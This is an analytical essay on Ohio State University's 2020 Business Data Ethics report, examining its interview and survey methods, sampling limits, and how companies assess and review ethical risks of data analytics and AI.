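# Ohio State's 2020 Report on Business Data Ethics

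## What is the report, and which companies can it speak for?

Ohio State University's *Business Data Ethics* is a 113-page study of how companies deal with the harm that their lawful use of data and artificial intelligence (AI) may do to people. Its subtitle is *Emerging Trends in the Governance of Advanced Analytics and AI*. Six researchers wrote it, drawing on 23 interviews and a small online survey. The university's law school released it on 2 October 2020 through its Program on Data and Governance.

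"Advanced analytics" covers techniques such as machine learning that find patterns in large data sets and use them to predict or decide. *Business Data Ethics* (Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues, 2024), the book that grew out of the report, opens with a real case. An American company that issued credit cards to people with poor credit compared its past customers and found that those who had defaulted had used their cards far more often at pawn shops, massage parlours and marriage counsellors. It then halved the credit limits of current customers who spent money in the same places. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company in 2008 over misleading statements about the scoring model. Using the model was not the offence, so someone at the company still had to decide whether paying a marriage counsellor was a good reason to halve a customer's credit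 limit.

Companies in the study used the term "data ethics" for decisions about which legal uses of data and AI to refuse or change. Data ethics management means the standards, roles and procedures a company uses to make those decisions. Scholars of business regulation have an older term, "beyond compliance", for doing more than the law requires. They had applied it mainly to pollution and to working conditions in supply chains before the Ohio State team applied it to data.

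The team asked three questions. Which threats do leading companies in this field think their use of data and AI creates for other people? Why do they act on those threats if the law does not require them to? And which standards, management structures, procedures and technical tools do they use to do so? According to Ohio State University's summary, the report addresses these questions in that order and ends with corporate projects that use analytics for the public good.

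### The authors, the money and the three texts

Dennis Hirsch, a law professor who directs the program, led the project. In an essay for the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a data-policy think tank, Hirsch recalled wondering what "data ethics" meant and how organisations achieved it in practice. He wrote that he then persuaded colleagues from four other fields to help find out. They were the sociologists Timothy Bartley and Davon Norris, Aravind Chandrasekaran from the business school, the computer scientist Srinivasan Parthasarathy, and Piers Norris Turner, a philosopher who directs the university's Center for Ethics and Human Values (CEHV). By the time the report came out, Bartley had a post at Washington University in St. Louis and Norris was still a doctoral student, according to Ohio State University's *Data ethics team including CEHV Director Piers Turner releases major report*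 (2020).

Funding came from the program itself, the Risk Institute at Ohio State's business school, and a gift from Facebook (now Meta). The acknowledgements in the book give no amounts. Facebook had an obvious stake in how people judge corporate self-regulation. The authors still chose the Cambridge Analytica affair as their example of the highest-profile breach of data ethics. In that case, a political consultancy took data on 87 million Facebook users, inferred their personality types and aimed political advertisements at them accordingly.

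The research appeared in three versions. Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues' *Corporate Data Ethics* (2019), a paper dated 10 September 2019, presented first observations and quotations from the interviews, before the survey. Its eight authors were the six above plus Keir Lamont and Christina Drummond. The 2020 report added the survey and was the project's final report. The third version was a book, which Ohio State University's *New Book on Business Data Ethics* (2023) announced in November 2023 and which has a 2024 copyright date. The book draws on the same interviews and survey, but adds the authors' later commentary on ChatGPT and recent legislation. The 2018 interviews did not discuss ChatGPT, and the questions used "big data analytics", the more common term at the time, rather than "advanced analytics".

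### The interviews and the survey

For the interviews, the researchers began with people they already knew who were prominent in managing the risks of analytics or in advising companies about them. They then asked each person to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling, which suits hard-to-reach groups such as senior managers. According to the book's chapter on method, they spoke to 23 people between September 2017 and March 2019 (the 2019 paper gives 2018 to 2019), all but one of them by phone. The interviews lasted between 60 and 160 minutes and averaged 75. The researchers transcribed them, sorted the material by topic and read it closely for recurring themes.

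Fourteen of the 23 worked for companies. The other nine advised companies while working at law firms, think tanks and consultancies. Job titles included privacy officer, data ethics officer, counsel, compliance executive and partner. The most typical figure in the study is the chief privacy officer, who is responsible for how a company handles personal information and complies with privacy law. Hirsch and colleagues list the industries as telecommunications, information technology, social media, pharmaceuticals and insurance, and they also quote people from retail and health care. *Data Ethics* (Hirsch, 2019), an article for a risk management magazine, also mentions retail and health companies.

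The team drew on the interviews to design the survey, which ran from November 2019 to January 2020. Executives rarely answer questionnaires from strangers, so the researchers asked five industry-oriented associations and think tanks to send the link to their members: the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Future of Privacy Forum, the Information Accountability Foundation, and the Software and Information Industry Association. A company that belonged to more than one group received only one link. The five groups sent a reminder after a week.

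The survey link went to 246 companies. Fifty-one responded, about 21%, but only 24 finished the questionnaire, just under 10%. Hirsch and colleagues note that such rates are fairly normal for surveys of corporate managers. They base their results on a "core sample" of the 31 respondents who answered the question about what policies their company had for the risks of analytics. Only 22 of them completed the whole survey.

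Hirsch wrote in the essay that the team interviewed 23 practitioners and "surveyed fifty more", which is misleading shorthand. Fifty is the right count of everyone who responded at all, but the survey percentages are based on at most 31 companies, and often fewer. Judging by the published percentages, 29 respondents answered the questions about executive titles, 28 said who was responsible for ethical risks, 27 described their company's review process, and 22 answered the question on ethics training. One company changing its answer would move these percentages by three to five points.

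### Large companies, technology companies, American companies

The report describes its survey sample as skewed towards larger organisations. About 30% of the core sample had more than 40,000 employees, and a similar share had more than $15 billion in revenue. But almost half had fewer than 10,000 employees, and the smallest size band was fewer than 250, so "large companies" is only partly accurate. A company with 9,000 staff is big by most standards, but running an ethics review there is very different from running one at a company with 40,000. A sample of 31 is too small to show much about each size band separately.

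The spread across industries is easier to see with the percentages turned back into companies:

| Industry | Share of core sample | Number of companies implied |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology | 41.9% | 13 |
| Communications, media and advertising | 16.1% | 5 |
| Banking, finance and insurance | 16.1% | 5 |
| Industrial and professional services | 16.1% | 5 |
| Health care and pharmaceuticals | 9.7% | 3 |

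Hirsch and colleagues write that most respondents worked for information technology companies, but by their own figures this group was the largest, not a majority. Averages across the sample still reflect technology companies to a considerable degree. Three health care companies represent an industry that has its own long tradition of ethics review. Retail is not among the survey's industries, although a retailer's privacy manager supplies some of the most concrete interview material in the book.

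The report describes the companies as US-based, and its legal background is American. Respondents who said that the law did not clearly cover some risk were talking about a country where privacy law applied only to certain sectors. Claims about European practice therefore need separate evidence. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing commercial data ethics*, gathered some at about the same time, but from an even smaller sample of nine interviewees, who all lived or worked in Europe.

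### Who chose to answer

Size, industry and country are at least visible in the tables. Self-selection is harder to correct for, and it probably matters more.

The team chose its interviewees for their prominence in data ethics, which is a sensible way to learn how a new practice works but can't show how common it is. It also relied on referrals, and people tend to recommend colleagues whose work they know and respect. Such colleagues go to the same conferences and pick up the same vocabulary. Hirsch and colleagues find the consistency of the answers about risk "striking", but grant in the same passage that both samples are small, suffer from selection bias, and "can tell us only about a specific set of companies". The way the team found its respondents makes the consistency less surprising. Agreement among 23 people linked by referral, and between them and the members of five organisations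 that work on data and privacy, is much weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

The nine advisers raise a related problem. Their view across many companies is useful, but they are one step removed from the decisions and make their living from companies that take the subject seriously. In the book's passage on companies that act early to prevent, shape or prepare for regulation, every quotation illustrating those three aims comes from Interviewee 7, a consultant. The description may well be accurate, but it is one consultant's view of what clients are thinking, and a reader could easily mistake it for several companies' own accounts.

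The companies in the survey selected themselves twice, first when they joined an organisation concerned with data and privacy, and again when someone there chose to answer questions about data ethics. This matters for the questions on whether anyone at the company had seen certain published ethics frameworks. Three of the five frameworks listed came from the Information Accountability Foundation, the Software and Information Industry Association and the Future of Privacy Forum, which had also distributed the survey to their members. High awareness of these frameworks among those members is therefore almost no evidence of awareness at other companies.

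Hirsch and colleagues expect their results to give a more optimistic picture than a larger or more random sample would. They call the study exploratory and write that they are "unable to make strong claims". They also acknowledge that several of their comparisons between groups of companies are not statistically significant, and they offer these as leads for later research.

### A worked example: one company in six

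The figure for chief data ethics officers, then a new executive post, illustrates the combined uncertainty. In the survey, 17.2% of companies had one. The book gives only the percentage, but within the core sample of 31, the only whole numbers that produce it are 5 companies out of 29.

Suppose for a moment that those 29 were a random draw from some large population of companies. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate, from a small sample, the range of population shares that fit the result reasonably well. With $\hat p = 5/29$, $n = 29$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

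$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The midpoint is 21.1% and the margin is 13.5 percentage points either way, so the interval runs from 7.6% to 34.5%. If one drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true share. The survey is compatible with anywhere from one company in thirteen to one in three having such an officer.

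Even that is generous, because the formula accounts only for random sampling error, and the 29 companies were not a random sample. Of the 246 companies that received the survey, 217 did not answer this question. If those companies had data ethics officers at half the rate of the ones that answered, the share among all 246 would be about 10%. If none of them had one, it would be 2%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Even the full 246 were members of five organisations, not a cross-section of American business.

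Still, one can often guess the direction of the error. Companies that care about data ethics were more likely to join these organisations and more likely to answer. Hirsch and colleagues also argue that committed companies were probably over-represented, and yet few of them had created the post. The post was therefore rare in 2019, and probably rarer among companies at large than 17% suggests. Findings that something is rare are thus fairly reliable, but more caution is needed when something appears to be common. For example, almost 90% of the companies (26 of 29) had a chief privacy officer, but one would expect companies that join privacy organisations to have one.

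### The view from the top

Nearly everything in the study is what senior people said about their own companies or their clients, a limitation that a bigger and better sample would not have removed. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not check how far high-level policy matches the daily work of engineers and other employees. If a privacy officer describes a review procedure, the interview is good evidence that the procedure exists and that the officer thinks it matters, but the officer may not know whether a team under deadline pressure actually sends its project for review. Hirsch and colleagues also decline to conclude from data ethics managers' testimony that their work makes the company more successful, because the managers have a vested interest in believing that it does.

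Other methods can get closer. *Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020), published nine days before the Ohio State report, studied the people responsible for ethics inside Silicon Valley companies. It combined interviews with ethnographic observation, in which researchers watch people at work.

The Ohio State team says it asked what companies were doing and why, without evaluating whether those practices work. The university invited businesses interested in "best practices" to the webinars that accompanied the report's release, but at the end of the book Hirsch and colleagues write, "Current practice is not the same as best practice." They call on other scholars to find out which approaches "do not work very well at all".

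## What do companies mean by data ethics, and why do they pursue it?

CompuCredit, an Atlanta firm that marketed Visa cards to Americans with poor credit, cut people's credit limits for paying a marriage counsellor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued it in June 2008. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008), CompuCredit's scoring model penalised customers for taking cash advances and for using the card at eight kinds of business: marriage counsellors, personal counsellors, pawnshops, massage parlours, bars, billiard halls, tyre repair shops and direct marketers. Some customers ended up with a limit below what they already owed, and CompuCredit then charged them a fee for exceeding it.

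In the book, Hirsch and colleagues write that CompuCredit halved the credit limits of customers the model flagged. In the FTC's slightly different account, the company withheld half of the credit line from many new cardholders until the fourth month, wherever they shopped. The cuts based on the model were a separate practice, and the FTC did not say how large those cuts were.

The FTC objected that CompuCredit had not properly told customers about the model. From early 2005 the small print mentioned that "behavior scoring" might affect a customer's credit limit, but the agency thought few people would notice. In December the FTC (2008) announced a settlement in which CompuCredit admitted no violation, agreed to reverse fees, and accepted rules against misleading marketing. The agency expected customers to receive more than $114 million in credits. The announced terms did not stop the company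 from scoring people by where they shopped.

Hirsch and colleagues give arguments for and against lowering the credit limits of customers who seek marriage counselling. Fewer defaults let a lender offer more cards at lower rates, and a lower limit may keep a struggling customer out of deeper debt. But the policy punishes people for trying to save a marriage, may discourage others from seeking counselling, and could harm one race or sex more than another.

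Companies in the study called this kind of decision data ethics. In the essay for the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, Hirsch wrote that they meant going beyond legal requirements to reduce risk to individuals and society, not following a particular ethical philosophy. In the 2019 magazine article, Hirsch included harm to the company among the risks and called the activity risk management.

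### Why privacy law was not enough

Companies had traditionally relied on consent. US privacy law rests on the Fair Information Practices, principles under which a company tells people what it will collect and why, gives them some choice, and keeps to the stated purpose. A company that followed them could feel fairly comfortable, but the interviewees thought that advanced analytics undermined this approach.

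A company starts by assembling a very large data set, often from several sources. It may be several steps removed from whoever collected the information, which makes it hard to go back and ask people for permission. Analysts then search the data for patterns. As Interviewee 21 pointed out, the whole purpose is to discover correlations that nobody anticipated, so the company doesn't yet know how it will use the data when it should be telling people. It could ask them to agree in advance to any future use, but Interviewee 22 doubted that this would be meaningful consent.

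Even a company with a clear purpose is asking people to judge inferences they can't see. Hirsch uses the example of the retailer Target, which inferred from some women's purchases that they were probably pregnant and sent them advertisements for baby goods. One father learned of his teenage daughter's pregnancy from these advertisements. A shopper may be happy for a store to know what she buys without realising that her purchases can also reveal that she is pregnant.

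The law's scope was also a problem, because its sector-by-sector coverage left social media, data brokers and search engines lightly regulated. It applied mainly to information that identifies a person. Privacy law arguably doesn't cover a company that removes identifying details before analysis, even though the company can still build a predictive model from the remaining data and use it on people.

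Some of the harm has little to do with privacy. A lender could have every applicant's informed consent and still use a model that turns down more women than men for no good reason. Consent rules give individuals control over their own information, but that doesn't help much against a pattern of discrimination that no single applicant can see.

Hirsch and colleagues conclude that some companies were shifting their focus, on their own initiative, from getting people's consent to avoiding harm. I think that is a fair reading of the interviews, but a less flattering one is also possible.

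Interviewee 19 found the ethics conversation interesting because it raised the question of when ethics would let a company use data without consent. Interviewee 22 said that where meaningful consent is impossible, "you need another basis on which to do what you're doing." On this view, data ethics also lets companies justify projects that a strict reading of the consent rules would block. The same review procedure can serve both purposes, and readers can't tell from a description of it which one dominates.

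### Nine risks

An infographic by Hirsch and colleagues, issued under the 2020 report's subtitle, lists nine risks to people and society. The book lists the same nine, with examples from the interviews.

Invasion of privacy here mostly means inferring sensitive facts from harmless-looking data. Interviewee 23 said some cases feel creepy, such as Facebook guessing which users were Jewish and sending them greetings for the Jewish New Year, while others can be dangerous, such as advertisers outing gay teenagers to their parents. Another interviewee described a smart toothbrush maker under economic pressure to sell brushing data to insurers, who could use it to estimate the risk of heart disease.

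Bias against protected classes, such as races, sexes and religions, can be deliberate, but it more often comes from the data. Amazon trained a tool to screen job applications on the CVs of its existing staff, who were mostly men. The tool learned to reject applicants whose CVs showed they were women, and Amazon abandoned it. Interviewees found it harder to decide what to do when the data were accurate. For example, if women show less interest online in certain well-paid jobs, a company has to decide whether to still advertise those jobs equally to both sexes. Doing so may make the algorithm less accurate, and Interviewee 19 reported that the company's AI staff wanted someone to tell them when to accept that loss of accuracy.

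Manipulation means finding people's weak points and exploiting them, as a lender would if it predicted who had early dementia and offered them predatory loans. Power imbalances grow when a business knows far more about its customers than they know about it. For example, a seller that can estimate the most each customer would pay can charge that amount. The book quotes no interviewee on this risk, so it is hard to tell how much companies worried about it.

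Errors can come from bad data or faulty algorithms. A mistake in marketing annoys a customer, but mistakes in military work can do far more harm. Interviewee 10, whose company did such work, told its engineers that they were in effect pointing a loaded gun at someone. Opacity and procedural unfairness make errors worse, because people can't find out why an algorithm decided against them or challenge the decision. Interviewee 21 gave the example of a traveller who is put on the No Fly List because of a wrong inference and has no way to correct it.

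The other three are displacement of labour, pressure to conform, and intentional, harmful use. Interviewee 10 worried that driverless vehicles would put truckers and cab drivers out of work, and doubted that the industry took any responsibility. Only one interviewee raised pressure to conform, fearing that people will start behaving in whatever way they think will get them a good result from the algorithm. Harmful use refers mainly to what customers do with a company's tools. One company debated whether to sell to customers with possible links to the Chinese government, which might have used the technology to identify members of the Uighur minority by their faces.

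### Which risks got attention

The survey asked how much attention companies gave each of seven risks and how well current law addressed them. The table shows six of the risks. Nearly half of respondents said the seventh, unfair predictions that cause undue harm, received a great deal of attention. All these figures come from the book.

| Risk | Attention from companies | Coverage in current law |
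|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A great deal, according to 80% | Often ambiguous |
| Discrimination | A great deal, according to nearly half | Clearest of the seven, but ambiguous to over 40% |
| Lack of transparency | A great deal, according to nearly half | Often absent |
| Errors | A great deal, according to slightly fewer | Often absent |
| Manipulation | Most often "some" | Often ambiguous |
| Displacement of workers | Mostly none, or not relevant | Most often absent |

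The right-hand column records managers' opinions of the law, which a court might not share. Still, if companies practise data ethics to fill gaps in the law, one would expect them to worry most about the risks they think the law covers least. Transparency fits that expectation reasonably well. Displacement of workers does not, since managers think the law covers it least and companies also give it the least attention. Privacy gets the most attention, and most of these companies already employed a senior executive to handle it. How seriously a company takes a risk may therefore depend a good deal on who is already responsible for it.

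Hirsch and colleagues write that most respondents rated displacement as essentially irrelevant. But the published category, "Not relevant or has not received attention", combines companies that see no ethical issue in automation with those that see one and ignore it.

More than 60% of respondents considered manipulation relevant, but they mostly said it got only some attention. This surprised the authors, as it was less than two years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. One possible explanation is that manipulation is uncomfortably close to marketing. A company can oppose discrimination without questioning how it makes money, but to take manipulation seriously, it has to ask when its own advertising goes too far. Companies did have informal tests for this, but they were little more than gut feeling.

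Hirsch and colleagues write that harmful bias seemed to be among the interviewees' top concerns, and perhaps the top one, but privacy was far ahead in the survey. This difference may reflect who answered the survey, since privacy and data organisations distributed it.

### Six motives

Why would a company spend money on risks that the law allows it to ignore? Hirsch and colleagues group the answers under six motives.

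Interviewees most readily cited reputation and trust as reasons to pursue data ethics. Retailers worried about their reputation with customers. Other companies worried more about regulators, who might scrutinize a company more closely after a scandal even if it had broken no law. Interviewee 9 thought business customers mattered more than consumers because consumers don't read privacy policies, while a firm signing a contract worth millions reads every word.

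The second motive was expected regulation, which companies hoped to prevent, shape or prepare for. Almost 70% of survey respondents expected new state regulation of big data analytics within five years, and almost half expected federal regulation.

Recruitment mattered most to companies that employed data scientists, who were scarce and could easily leave. Interviewee 10 said technology companies compete in two markets, one for customers and one for talent. Hirsch cites Google's response to employees who objected to its work for the Defense Department.

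The fourth motive is faster and better decisions. A company with no way to decide whether a project is acceptable may never approve it. Interviewee 7, the consultant quoted earlier on regulation, called this "reticence risk" and said it led some organisations to use only 30% or 40% of their data, or of its value. An ethics process that can approve projects lets such a company do more analytics, so companies may pursue data ethics partly to use more personal data.

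Interviewees cited competitive advantage surprisingly often as a reason to pursue data ethics. Some thought customers would prefer a company they trusted, and others thought ethical review led to better products. Interviewee 14 presented ethics questions to colleagues as questions about improving the product, because people who hear "ethics review" assume someone is accusing them of something.

Finally, some interviewees said their companies acted on their values. Hirsch reports that these interviewees were especially concerned about discriminating against protected classes, which they and their companies simply did not want to do.

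In the essay, Hirsch wrote that some companies pursue data ethics because of a founder's or chief executive's values, but that most do so because they believe it makes them more competitive and profitable. The book's summary also describes the motives as mostly strategic. That is plausible, but the interviews can't establish what share of companies have each motive, and according to the book's own chapter on motives, they don't show which motives matter most.

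### What the survey can say about motives

Hirsch and colleagues found that companies under more pressure were more likely to have a policy for managing the risks of big data, as we would expect if outside pressure drives data ethics. More than 75% of companies in industries that had faced critical media coverage had such a policy, compared with 40% in other industries. The figures were about 75% and 50% for pressure from advocacy groups, and about 80% and 58% for pressure from employees or investors.

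None of these differences was statistically significant. The media percentages would fit, for example, 10 of 13 companies against 4 of 10. Assigning those 14 policies at random among the 23 companies would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. That is suggestive, but most researchers would want much stronger evidence before relying on it.

A larger sample would not show whether media pressure led companies to adopt data ethics policies. Big consumer brands attract journalists and can also afford to write policies, so size alone could produce the pattern. A manager who runs a data ethics programme is also more likely to remember bad press about the industry. The dates do little to settle the question because the periods overlap. About half of respondents said that media pressure on their industry began between 2015 and 2019, and almost three-quarters of those companies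 adopted their policies between 2016 and 2019.

Other comparisons are weaker still. About 86% of companies selling mainly to consumers had a policy, compared with 57% of those selling mainly to businesses, which doesn't fit Interviewee 9's view that business customers are more demanding. But the p-value was 0.21, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five if there were no real difference. The authors also see a positive association between having a policy and expecting state regulation, but the pattern is uneven. About 75% of respondents who somewhat agreed that regulation was coming had a policy, compared with 60% of those who strongly agreed.

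The evidence that data ethics benefits companies comes mostly from people whose jobs depend on data ethics. Later evidence has the same weakness. In *Responsible AI Management*, Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz reported on a 2023 survey with 75 responses, in which companies said they gained more from better products, greater trust and lower risk than from living up to their values. Grabmeier (2024), in *Responsible AI practices help companies create value*, reported that the prominence of product quality surprised Hirsch. The survey was open only to people who said they could put a value on their company's programme, and the benefits of a programme may differ from a company's reasons for starting it.

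### A "social license to operate"

Hirsch and colleagues use a theory from research on environmental management to explain the motives together. A factory can stay within its pollution permit and still face angry neighbours, hostile journalists and suspicious inspectors. It also needs a "social license to operate", meaning enough public acceptance to carry on without constant trouble. Companies therefore do more than the law requires to show that they meet public expectations. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that this acceptance increasingly also depends on how a company uses data.

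The researchers developed this theory using a method called grounded theory, moving back and forth between their material and possible explanations until they found the best fit. Because they used the interviews and survey to develop the theory, that evidence can't also count as independent confirmation of it.

The theory explains well why companies worry about reputation, regulators and employees, and perhaps why they neglect displaced workers, who may never have been their customers or staff. It explains their treatment of manipulation less well. Cambridge Analytica was the most public data scandal of the period, so if companies mainly respond to public expectations, manipulation should have been near the top of their list.

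### Is reputation management ethics?

Hirsch acknowledges that the term "data ethics" suggests companies study human rights and moral philosophy, which they don't necessarily do. In the 2021 CyberWire podcast episode *The attempted insurrection, Congressional cybersecurity, and data ethics*, he described data ethics as corporate social responsibility for the algorithmic economy. Turner, the team's philosopher, similarly said in CEHV's *Data Ethics project highlighted by Forbes* that companies have to go beyond legal compliance to keep their reputation and their customers' trust, but then struggle to identify clear principles.

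Arguably, a company's motives don't matter much. A customer who keeps her credit limit is no worse off if the company acted to protect its brand rather than on principle. Self-interest may also be more dependable than conscience, since it remains when the chief executive changes.

A company's concern for its reputation protects people only from harm that others can discover and are likely to blame on the company. Many of the nine risks are hard to see from outside. A job applicant rarely learns that a model rejected her, and a shopper doesn't know what price the next customer was offered. CompuCredit's customers had little chance of working out that visiting a counsellor had reduced their access to credit. To protect its reputation, a company could have dropped the model or made sure that nobody found out about it. It would have had a reason to prefer dropping the model only if it thought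 the practice might be wrong.

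## How do companies decide what is acceptable, and who decides?

Hirsch told CyberWire that some companies use the term "should we" questions for decisions about whether to go ahead with a data project that is legal and technically possible. The Ohio State team expected companies to use published ethical principles to help answer these questions. Many sets were available, and a 2019 study by Anna Jobin and colleagues, which the book cites, analysed 84 of them. But Hirsch and colleagues report that only three of the 14 interviewees who worked for companies mentioned formal principles when explaining how their company made decisions. The other eleven described informal tests.

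### Does it sound right?

At one leading technology company, lawyers gave sensitive or unusual projects an "ear test", listening to a description and asking themselves whether it sounded like a bad idea. Projects that passed went on to the full review board. Interviewee 6, a privacy officer, asked, "Would my mother think this is okay?" Colleagues of Interviewee 21 spoke of a grandmother test and a newspaper test. Interviewee 10 asked whether a project was creepy and whether you would want to live in the world it creates.

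Hirsch and colleagues find two ideas behind these tests. One is to stay within what customers, regulators and others expect, and the other is the Golden Rule of treating people as you would want them to treat you. Both suit companies that pursue data ethics mainly to protect their reputation. They are also quick to apply, whereas Interviewee 16, a privacy manager at a health care company, worried that philosophical debate would lead to "analysis paralysis".

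Principles are hard to apply because they conflict and because people interpret them differently. For example, accepting the principles of beneficence (doing good) and justice doesn't settle whether CompuCredit should have set lower credit limits for customers who paid a marriage counsellor. The policy may keep some customers out of debt, but it may also deter others from getting counselling. It seems unjust, but a lender could reply that it is also unfair to charge reliable customers higher interest rates to cover defaults that the company could have predicted.

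Interviewee 10's company had a short list of principles, including one against supporting work that represses speech. It was unclear whether helping European police prosecute hate speech would break that rule. *What is ‘ethical AI’ and how can companies achieve it?* (Hirsch and Turner, 2023) reports that the company tried to turn its principles into questions developers could ask themselves, but gave up after 34 pages.

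The split between three interviewees and eleven is less sharp than it looks. Interviewee 10, whose company had formal principles, is also the source of the creepiness test. Interviewee 16, who was drafting a code of data ethics, thought asking whether something "feels right" was not enough. But to make the principle of autonomy usable for data scientists, Interviewee 16 first explained it as empathy with customers, then asked the data scientists whether they felt right about what they were doing. Few of the people making these decisions had studied ethics. Of the 22 survey respondents who answered a question about their training, one had a degree in ethics, six had received some ethics training from outside their company, and twelve had a law degree.

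Hirsch and colleagues object that gut feeling is hard to teach or apply consistently. Another problem is that some harmful projects sound fine. "We will look for applicants who resemble our current staff" would sound acceptable to most people, yet that is roughly how Amazon ended up with a tool that rejected women. Creepiness is a fairly good guide to invasions of privacy but a poor one to discrimination and error, which people usually discover only by examining the results.

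### Writing decisions down

Some companies had firm rules against particular uses of data. One retailer refused to accept codes for customers' ethnicity from other companies. Others would not sell the data they had collected for marketing, or would not sell data to the government. Such rules are easy to follow, but they cover only situations someone has already thought about.

A few interviewees treated data ethics as ordinary risk management. Interviewee 7, a consultant, scored a project by subtracting the risks that remained after safeguards from its benefits. Done properly, this method makes a company consider everyone the project affects. But someone still has to decide how much profit or convenience justifies a given harm, and Hirsch and colleagues point out that this decision again depends on principles, public expectations or intuition.

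Ohio State's 2020 Report on Business Data Ethics argues that companies need written policy and that recording past decisions is one good way to produce it. Interviewee 21, from the pharmaceutical industry, described how this worked. An employee with a new project first checks the company's rules on data. If the rules are unclear, the employee asks a trained colleague, and the company adds the answer to its rules. "It's like case law," Interviewee 21 said. At Interviewee 16's health care company, a proposal could go through review faster if it resembled one the reviewers had already seen. But Interviewee 10's company did not reliably record its decisions, and staff left so often that someone with less than ten years there was one of its more senior people.

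Precedent should make decisions more consistent, and new staff can learn from it, but it doesn't make the first decision better. If a lender's reviewers approve lower credit limits for customers who use pawnshops, the next team may argue that customers who see marriage counsellors are a similar case, and the reviewers may agree without much thought. Courts usually hear both sides and give reasons, and the loser can often appeal, whereas a cardholder would not even know that there had been a case. The evidence for relying on precedent is also thin, since only two interviewees described such a system, both in heavily regulated industries.

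### Who is responsible?

The researchers asked survey respondents who had primary responsibility for the ethical risks of big data analytics. The percentages in the book fit 28 companies:

| Primary responsibility | Share | Number of companies implied |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy officer or similar | 32.1% | 9 |
| Legal or compliance executive or manager | 32.1% | 9 |
| Data ethics officer or similar | 14.3% | 4 |
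| No one in particular | 10.7% | 3 |
| Other | 7.1% | 2 |
| Other high-level officer, such as a chief data officer | 3.6% | 1 |

Companies mostly gave the job of deciding what is acceptable to people who already dealt with personal data or the law. Interviewee 10's privacy team had become the "de facto ethics team" because colleagues brought it questions that went far beyond privacy. Interviewee 16's department moved from compliance to legal to avoid a box-ticking approach. Interviewee 10's company also employed philosophers with doctorates, who helped it think through questions such as whether to create encrypted communications that governments could not read.

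Only 17.2% of companies had a chief data ethics officer, while 89.7% had a chief privacy officer. A chief privacy officer deals mainly with privacy law and information that identifies people. The chief data ethics officer is a newer and broader role, responsible for any data about people that the company could use to harm them, and for risks such as bias and manipulation as well as privacy. With a model like CompuCredit's, a privacy officer would check whether the company had told customers about the scoring, and a data ethics officer would also have to decide whether the company should score people that way.

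Interviewee 20's chief executive wanted the word "compliance" removed from the job title because the work was about customer trust. A new name did not always mean new work. Interviewee 6 had described the company's programme as ethical data use for about five years before it was officially renamed, a few weeks before the interview. Some companies combined the data ethics post with another, so counting data ethics officers probably understates how many companies had someone doing the job.

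Hirsch and colleagues argue that data ethics was turning from a compliance task into a strategic one, and at one company the strategy office created the role. But privacy and legal executives were still in charge at almost two-thirds of the companies surveyed, so the shift to strategy was more a forecast than a description of 2019.

### A project goes to review

When an analyst at a lender proposes a model like CompuCredit's, someone first has to notice that it raises an ethical question. At some companies, particularly in Silicon Valley, ethics staff toured the business units, asked developers about their projects and often settled problems on the spot. This is fast, but a small team can't see everything. Interviewee 10's team had 12 people for 2,000 deployments around the world and worried about what it was missing. Moss and Metcalf similarly write that technology companies are good at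 solutions that scale, while ethical harms depend on very specific contexts.

Other companies, often larger and more established, placed a junior privacy or ethics employee in each business unit. This person might hear about the lender's model early, perhaps because the company had given its analysts a checklist of ethical questions. They would settle easy cases and refer hard ones to a central team. Interviewee 1 compared the system to an emergency room, where staff treat cuts and scrapes themselves but send broken bones to a doctor.

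Interviewee 6's company did about 800 reviews a year. A security specialist, a lawyer and an engineer could approve an ordinary project quickly, but a large, new one might take two weeks. Such a system can handle far more projects than a touring team, but it relies heavily on the judgment of the most junior person in it. If that person thinks marriage counselling is just another spending category, the central team may never hear about the model.

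At the centre, either one senior executive or a data ethics committee makes the decision. Interviewee 10's company used an executive, who could go straight to the chief executive. Committees usually included people from legal, privacy, security, communications, data analytics and engineering, along with the business unit that wanted the project. A committee takes longer to decide, but its members know different things. For example, the communications manager can anticipate press coverage of a lender using data about marriage counselling, and the data scientist can estimate how much accuracy the lender would lose without it.

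Hirsch and colleagues suggest that Silicon Valley companies tend to choose speed, while older and more regulated companies choose deliberation and should make better decisions as a result. They also expect the gap in speed to narrow as committees build precedents that junior staff can apply on their own. This is plausible, but they did not measure the quality of the decisions, and they cite only Interviewee 10 for the fast approach. Interviewee 14, the ethics lead at a large technology company, described a team from several departments that discussed a project until everyone agreed.

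Some committees could stop a project, while others could only advise the business unit. Microsoft's AI ethics committee, AETHER, had vetoed major sales contracts on ethical grounds, according to press coverage cited in the book. Advice can still influence a decision, since an executive who ignores it will look bad if something goes wrong. But if the lender's committee can only advise, the people who expect to profit from the model make the final decision.

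Most committees worked by consensus, which in principle lets any member block a project. In practice, Interviewee 14's team kept adjusting a project until everyone was comfortable with it, and agreement "always happens". This is a good way to improve projects, but perhaps not to stop bad ones. Northeastern University's *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (2021) says that a committee needs a clear task and enough resources and power, and that organisations had almost no guidance on how to build one.

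In the survey, 33.3% of companies used formal review by a committee or similar body to identify ethical risks. This category included advisory boards and institutional review boards (which vet research on human subjects), so dedicated data ethics committees may have been rarer. Another 11.1% had formal review by a single person or office. About 41% had either informal review by a person or office (22.2%) or no process (18.5%).

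### Advice from outside

Only three of the 27 companies in the survey (11.1%) used an external advisory committee. Outsiders can notice problems that employees miss. A company that ran a search engine asked a consumer panel whether it should let people share all their searches on Facebook. Sharing would have been voluntary, but the panel unanimously advised against offering the option because people would not foresee the harm.

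Interviewee 10's company set up a standing board of academics and privacy advocates, partly because the ethics team "needed backup" in internal arguments. The members signed confidentiality agreements so the company could show them its technology and deployments. The agreements presumably also limited what members could tell the public, which makes such a board more useful for advice than as an outside check. Choosing members can also go wrong, as when Google appointed a polarising figure to an external council in 2019 and had to disband it a week after creating it.

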